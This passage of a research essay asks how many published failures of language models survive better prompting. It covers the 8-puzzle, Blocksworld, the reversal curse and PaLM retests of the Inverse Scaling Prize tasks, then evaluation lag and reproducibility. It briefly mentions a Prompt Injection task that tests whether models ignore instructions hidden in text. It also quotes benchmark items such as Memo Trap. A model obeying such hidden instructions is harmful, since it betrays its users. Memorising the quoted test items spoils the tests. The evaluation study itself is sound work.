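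MAKER's requests were just as short but included a strategy, which the model had to devise itself for the 8-puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the boards when it could write out a whole solution, so its score of zero with the move checker is a poor measure of its ability. A fairer test would keep the checker but also give the model its earlier plan and a list of visited boards.

#### Blocksworld

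Researchers have long studied planning with Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and others showed that large language models did badly on it. They found that adding worked examples to the prompt helped only on problems close to those examples. A model that had learned a general method from its prompt should have been able to apply it to larger or differently arranged stacks.

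Earlier models failed at the standard Blocksworld problems even with ordinary step-by-step prompting, but reasoning models later did much better, so the earlier failure isn't evidence of a fixed limit on language models. The 8-puzzle scores may also be out of date. GPT-5-Thinking was one of the strongest models available in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra has since done well at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also require planning ahead.

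### Do the surviving failures have a common cause?

These failures don't seem to share a single cause. Negated instructions and modified puzzles require the model to let one word outweigh a very familiar continuation. The 8-puzzle requires a long series of exact steps, much like adding long numbers without tools, and the board changes with each move. In the reversal curse, the model can't retrieve the fact from the information in the question.

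In each case, the help that worked supplied more than a cue like "Let's think step by step". A model can give a reversed fact when the prompt contains the fact or lists the possible answers. GPT-5-Thinking solved most of the 8-puzzle boards only when a program checked its moves and saved its progress. Even o1 did best on a modified problem when it also had the original problem and its solution.

Researchers tested some of these failures more thoroughly than others. Schepanowski and Ling tried only three main prompts, and Yan and colleagues combined one corrective instruction with a few kinds of examples. The evidence for the reversal curse is stronger because Berglund and colleagues checked the probabilities as well as the answers, and because the training objective gives a reason to expect the failure. The later experiments largely removed the failure by changing that objective.

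## What fraction of the negative results held up?

Nobody knows, because no one appears to have retested a representative sample of published failures with good elicitation. *Frontier Lag* comes closest in scale. It screened 112,303 papers and audited the 18,574 that test language models on applied tasks, but it recorded only which models each paper tested and how it described the results. It leaves rerunning the tests to future work, so it can't show whether any particular result would change today.

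### Why the famous cases can't supply the number

Many of the best-known negative results are well known because someone overturned them. Suppose researchers publish 100 negative results and later work overturns 20. If half of those 20 become famous, but only 5% of the other 80 do, there will be 10 famous overturned results and 4 famous survivors. Someone who counted only famous cases would conclude that 71% of negative results fail, when the true figure is 20%. In general, if a fraction f of results is overturned, and overturned and surviving results become famous at rates a and b, the overturned share of the famous cases is

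f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

and nobody has measured a or b.

Confirmations of a negative result are also less likely to be published, because a researcher who tries ten new prompts and finds that none of them helps has little to report. Bie and colleagues, for example, mentioned their unsuccessful prompts for long addition only in a footnote. Bowman (2021) notes in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers tend to repeat successes on each new generation of models, but not failures. Most negative results have probably never been retested.

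### Eleven failures collected in advance

A fair sample must consist of failures that someone picked before knowing how a retest would turn out. The best available one is small and comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks that show inverse scaling, meaning that larger language models do worse on them than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions and that 11 won prizes.

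Contestants submitted results from GPT-3 models, and the organizers then checked the trend on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a task that relied on a quirk of one model family was unlikely to win. The organizers also paid people to answer a sample of questions from each task, and their answers matched the answer key 98% to 100% of the time. A test with a wrong answer key would show inverse scaling because better models would disagree with the key more often.

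In a task called Memo Trap, one prompt is "Write a quote that ends in the word 'heavy': Absence makes the heart grow", and the model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder". A very small model hasn't learned the proverb, so it picks more or less at random. A larger one has learned it and tends to choose "fonder", the wrong answer.

A simple model shows what could happen as size increases further. Suppose that a language model follows the instruction with probability t. When it doesn't, it recites the proverb with probability d and otherwise guesses between the two options. Then

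accuracy = t + (1 − t) × (1 − d) / 2

and some invented values give this:

| Size of model | Follows the instruction (t) | Otherwise recites (d) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Large | 30% | 80% | 37% |
| Very large | 80% | 90% | 81% |

Accuracy falls and then rises, a pattern researchers call U-shaped scaling, even though the tendency to follow the instruction never declines. A score below 50% therefore doesn't show that the instruction has no effect on the model.

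### The retest with PaLM

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all eleven tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM. The largest, with 540 billion weights, took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the original contest. Using the contest's prompts and scoring, they classified four tasks as still inverse and six as U-shaped. Scores on the remaining task rose steadily with size. They suggest that U-shaped tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, like reciting the proverb, which only large models can ignore. They call this explanation speculative and didn't test it.

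They then tried adding a solved example to the prompt and, separately, adding the same example with its reasoning steps written out. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ten of the tasks for the smallest PaLM (1 billion weights) and the largest.

| Task | What the model has to do | Smallest, contest prompt | Largest, contest prompt | Largest, one example | Largest, example with steps |
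|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | 54.6 | 40.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | 71.5 | 44.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes | 92.6 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Modus Tollens | Infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | 100.0 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
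| Negation QA | Answer a question containing "not" | 43.7 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 89.0 |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8 | 59.9 | 72.8 | 32.5 |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that helps explain an event | 50.4 | 36.7 | 47.5 | 83.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 97.1 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation without copying the last answer | 22.0 | 90.6 | 79.3 | 64.5 |

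The eleventh task, Prompt Injection, tests whether a model ignores an instruction hidden in the text it is supposed to copy. With the contest prompt, the loss (higher is worse) rose from 0.3 for the smallest PaLM to 1.7 for the largest.

The last three columns come from the same weights, so differences between them reflect the prompt and the scoring. Adding steps to the example raised the largest PaLM's score on seven of the ten tasks, sometimes by a lot. On Pattern Matching Suppression, the score rose from 0.2% to 52.2%.

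Working in steps lowered the model's score by 40 points on Sig Figs and 15 on Repetitive Algebra. Part of this drop may come from the scoring. In the other tests, a script compared the probabilities of the listed options, but here the model had to write out an answer that exactly matched the expected one.

#### How many held up?

Wei and colleagues tested two kinds of single example. The official ones, supplied by the contest, paired each question with another question chosen at random. The fixed ones, which the table uses, were the same for every question in a task. The number of failures that held up depends on the prompt and even more on the criterion:

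| What counts as holding up | Contest prompt | Official example | Fixed example | Fixed example with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues classify the task as inverse | 4 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| The largest PaLM does worse than the smallest | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| The largest PaLM gets less than half right | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
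| The largest PaLM gets less than 90% right | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Someone could truthfully report that none of these failures persisted once the prompt included a single example, or that nine out of ten did, depending on whether they wanted to show that negative results seldom last or that they usually do.

The classifications in the first row are partly a matter of judgment. Wei and colleagues called Into the Unknown inverse, although accuracy rose from 36.0% to 36.7% between the two largest PaLM models. They called Memo Trap U-shaped because accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.2%. The distinction seems sensible, but if any improvement at the largest size counted as U-shaped, only Redefine would still be inverse with the contest prompt. In an earlier version of the paper, Redefine remained inverse even with one example, but that was due to an error in the contest's released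 data.

McKenzie and colleagues question the "U-shaped" label for Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and Negation QA because the larger PaLM models still did worse on them than small ones. Counting these three as failures would raise the number of negative results that held up from four to seven, and adding Modus Tollens for the same reason gives the eight in the second row. Wei and colleagues similarly concede that, with the official examples, the largest model did worse than the smallest or not substantially better on six of the ten tasks that were U-shaped or flat.

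Comparing the largest model with the smallest also has problems. The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so the smallest PaLM may have a perfect score only because it tends to answer yes. When prompted to reason in steps, the smallest PaLM can't produce useful ones, and its score on Resisting Correction drops from 96.1% to 0.8%, which almost any larger model would beat.

The last two rows are more useful for judging whether a model *can* do a task. With the best of the four prompts for each task, the largest PaLM got more than half of the answers right on all ten tasks, but it reached 90% on only four. People agreed with the answer key nearly every time. Better prompting removed the total failures, but on most tasks it didn't bring the model close to human performance.

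Eleven tasks is also a very small sample. Even if it were random, four out of eleven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 65%. It isn't random, because contestants were searching for tasks on which large models do badly. These failures may be unusually persistent, or unusually dependent on a trick in the wording.

#### The original models and newer ones

PaLM's results with the contest prompts refute only the prediction that scores would keep falling as models grew. PaLM wasn't in the contest, so its results can't overturn the findings about Gopher or the other original models. A stricter test is to give the original models better prompts. McKenzie and colleagues partly did this by adding up to 72 solved examples to the prompts for Gopher, Chinchilla (also from DeepMind), and a model from Anthropic.

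The extra examples improved the trend on Pattern Matching Suppression, Prompt Injection, Repetitive Algebra and Modus Tollens. In other cases, such as Memo Trap on Anthropic's model and Redefine on Gopher, they raised scores at every model size, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones. On Sig Figs, all the models did worse with the extra examples.

Only scattered results exist for newer models. McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4's scores on five tasks through private correspondence. The model was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, did well on Into the Unknown, had mixed results on Pattern Matching Suppression, and did worse than guessing on Memo Trap. OpenAI separately reported 100% on Hindsight Neglect. No published study seems to have rerun all eleven tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. A rerun would be harder to interpret, since the questions have been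 public for years and may be in the models' training data.

### Old failures cited against new models

A negative result can be correct about the model tested and still mislead readers about later ones. Bowman uses "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that make the best current systems seem much less capable than they are. His main example involves a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages of a reading-comprehension test. These sentences fooled leading programs but not people. On the harder of the two altered sets, the best program they studied scored 39, compared with 81 on the original test. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same set, but in 2020 another researcher still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

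To see how common such delays are, Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analyzed pretrained language models at NAACL 2021, a major language technology conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, released in 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, compared with two years at a second conference later in 2021.

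Ten papers from one conference are a tiny sample, and Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time and that using an older model makes it easier to reproduce earlier effects. But he shows that the choice of model can matter a lot. On one common-sense test with few training examples, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. DeBERTa worked with nearly the same software, so many of the BERT studies could have included it with little extra work.

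He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from tests built from questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on such a test however capable it is, and similar models will also do badly.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He acknowledges that hype exists and says it's probably worse in company publicity and the press. But he argues that exaggerating weaknesses is a poor remedy, because people who can see a system working will stop trusting the researchers who told them it couldn't.

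### How far behind is the research now?

In medical research on language models, the average time from a model's release to a study's publication rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) report this in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They collected 11,628 records on language models from the medical database PubMed and, where a record named a model, measured from the release of the newest one named.

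Some of this aging is unavoidable, since a model gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average age would have reached almost 33 months. Switching to newer models offset a little over half of the aging.

Randomized trials, which doctors generally trust most, had some of the longest lags. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. This lag seems to come from testing outdated model families rather than from the time trials take. Of the trials that named a model, 62% tested a family that its developer had stopped updating. The other 22 lagged no further behind than other kinds of studies, though 22 is a small number. Half of the trials that named a model didn't identify the version precisely enough for anyone to repeat them on the same weights.

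*Frontier Lag* measures the lag in capability instead of time, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The papers' lag is growing by about four points a year.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available said when the researchers ran their tests, so for most papers the audit assumed a date 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was lower, at 3.52 points. Papers that state their dates may be more careful in other ways, so this figure may not apply to the rest. By either estimate, the typical study tested a weaker model than the best one its researchers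 could have used.

About half of the abstracts (52.5%) stated their conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. Such broad claims are much easier to refute than narrow ones, because any newer model's success is enough. A count of negative results should therefore give separate fractions for narrow and broad claims.

The audit also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, but the data didn't meet its criteria for confirming this. Outdated models are a problem throughout this literature.

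A finding isn't necessarily wrong because the models it tested were old by the time it was published. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 hand-picked records, in which the newest model was typically about nine months old at publication, and cautions that age alone doesn't show how long a result will last. A study of a lasting mechanism can still be right years later, while a benchmark result may mislead within weeks if its harness isn't reported. We can use the lag to count the results that need rechecking, but not to estimate how many would change.

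### Where could a denominator come from?

Calculating this fraction requires a list of negative results, and two surveys are a starting point. *LLLMs* (2025) searched 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025 and found 14,648 on the limitations of language models. By 2025, such papers made up more than 30% of all papers on these models. The most common topic was reasoning, followed by generalization, hallucination, bias and security. The researchers released their annotated abstracts, so someone could draw a random sample from them. They would first have to remove the many papers that don't claim a model lacks an ability, such as most papers showing that a model is biased or easy to attack.

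de Wynter (2024), in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today’s LLM Research*, labeled over 2,000 papers for features that include the claim that a model cannot reason. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and hand checks found them about 92% accurate on average. Among papers that also claimed record-breaking results, claims that models can reason became more common between 2023 and 2024, while claims that they can't became rarer. This shows a change in what researchers wrote, which isn't the same as a count of overturned findings.

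De Wynter's collection would be a worse source for a sample because he selected the papers by citation count, which brings back the problem with famous cases. His results suggest that this problem may be smaller than expected, since he found no significant link between reporting negative results and being cited. However, that analysis covered only papers that claimed record results, which are not typical of papers about failure.

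### What gets in the way of retesting

Even a good list is of little use if nobody can rerun the experiments. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software*, looked at 85 studies from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024. They set out to repeat the studies that used OpenAI's models and came with apparently complete code and data:

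| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Code and data looked complete | 18 |
| Could actually be run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

Most of the obstacles were mundane. Of the 85 studies, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to be useful. Eight didn't name the model. Among the 18 that looked complete, the researchers found missing scripts, incompatible software versions and programming errors. Five could not be rerun because they depended on models that OpenAI had since retired.

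One study reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other programming languages. In 15 new runs by Angermeir and colleagues, the average never rose above 56%. The original study didn't say which version of GPT-4 it used, so they had to pick one, and nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from that choice.

The results show that both positive and negative findings depend on details that researchers often leave out. They don't show that negative findings are fragile, because these studies mostly reported what models can do. The missing details matter more for negative results, though, because a failure to reproduce a success already casts doubt on it, while a second failure at the same task adds little if the new tester had to guess the prompt.

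Companies can also prevent exact retests by withdrawing features, as OpenAI did with token probabilities, or by keeping test questions private, as Apple did with GSM-NoOp.

### How to do the count properly

A sound count would start with a random sample of papers from a fixed period, such as 200 from the *LLLMs* collection whose abstracts state that a named model fails at a task. The people choosing the papers shouldn't know what happened to the findings later. For each paper, they would record the narrow claim about the named model and any broader claim about language models. Someone would also check the answer key before any retest, because a faulty question shouldn't count as a failure by the model.

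The retest should use the same weights wherever they still exist. This favors open-weight models, which nobody can retire. Results that depend on a lost model belong in a separate group, because leaving them out would assume that they resemble the rest. If h of n results hold up and u are impossible to retest, the true share that would hold up lies between

h / n and (h + u) / n

Suppose that, of 200 negative results, 60 hold up, 40 are overturned and 100 cannot be retested. The share that held up could then be anywhere from 30% to 80%, a range too wide to be very useful. It may be better to sample only studies of open-weight models and accept that the answer applies only to those. Even then, 100 retested results would leave a margin of error of about ten points either way.

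Testing a newer model would also be useful, but its successes should count only against the broad claims. The testers would need fresh questions of the same type, since the newer model may have trained on the published ones.

Every result should be retested under the same limits on prompting, fixed in advance. Otherwise, testers would probably try harder on the failures they expected to overturn. The limits might allow ten prompt wordings, up to eight solved examples, a request to work in steps, a generous output limit and no outside tools. Testers would choose the best combination on one set of questions and report its score on another, as Jiang and colleagues did. Angermeir and colleagues used a simple limit, stopping after 30 runs or $500 per study. With a $500 cap, 200 retests would cost at most $100,000 in model use, though staff time would probably cost much more.

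The pass mark also has to be fixed in advance, as the PaLM results show. One reasonable rule would count a negative result as overturned if the new score is at least halfway from guessing to human performance, which is 75% on a two-option task that people always get right. By that standard, the largest PaLM, using the best of the four prompts, overturned seven of the ten failures for which accuracy is available. The other three, Redefine (71.4%), Pattern Matching Suppression (52.2%) and Sig Figs (74.2%), held up, though Sig Figs only narrowly. With a pass mark of 90%, six of the ten would hold up.

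The count would also need a comparison group of positive results, retested under the same rules. If 40% of both the negative and the positive results failed a retest, unreliable single tests of language models would be a more likely explanation than a serious problem with how researchers report failure.
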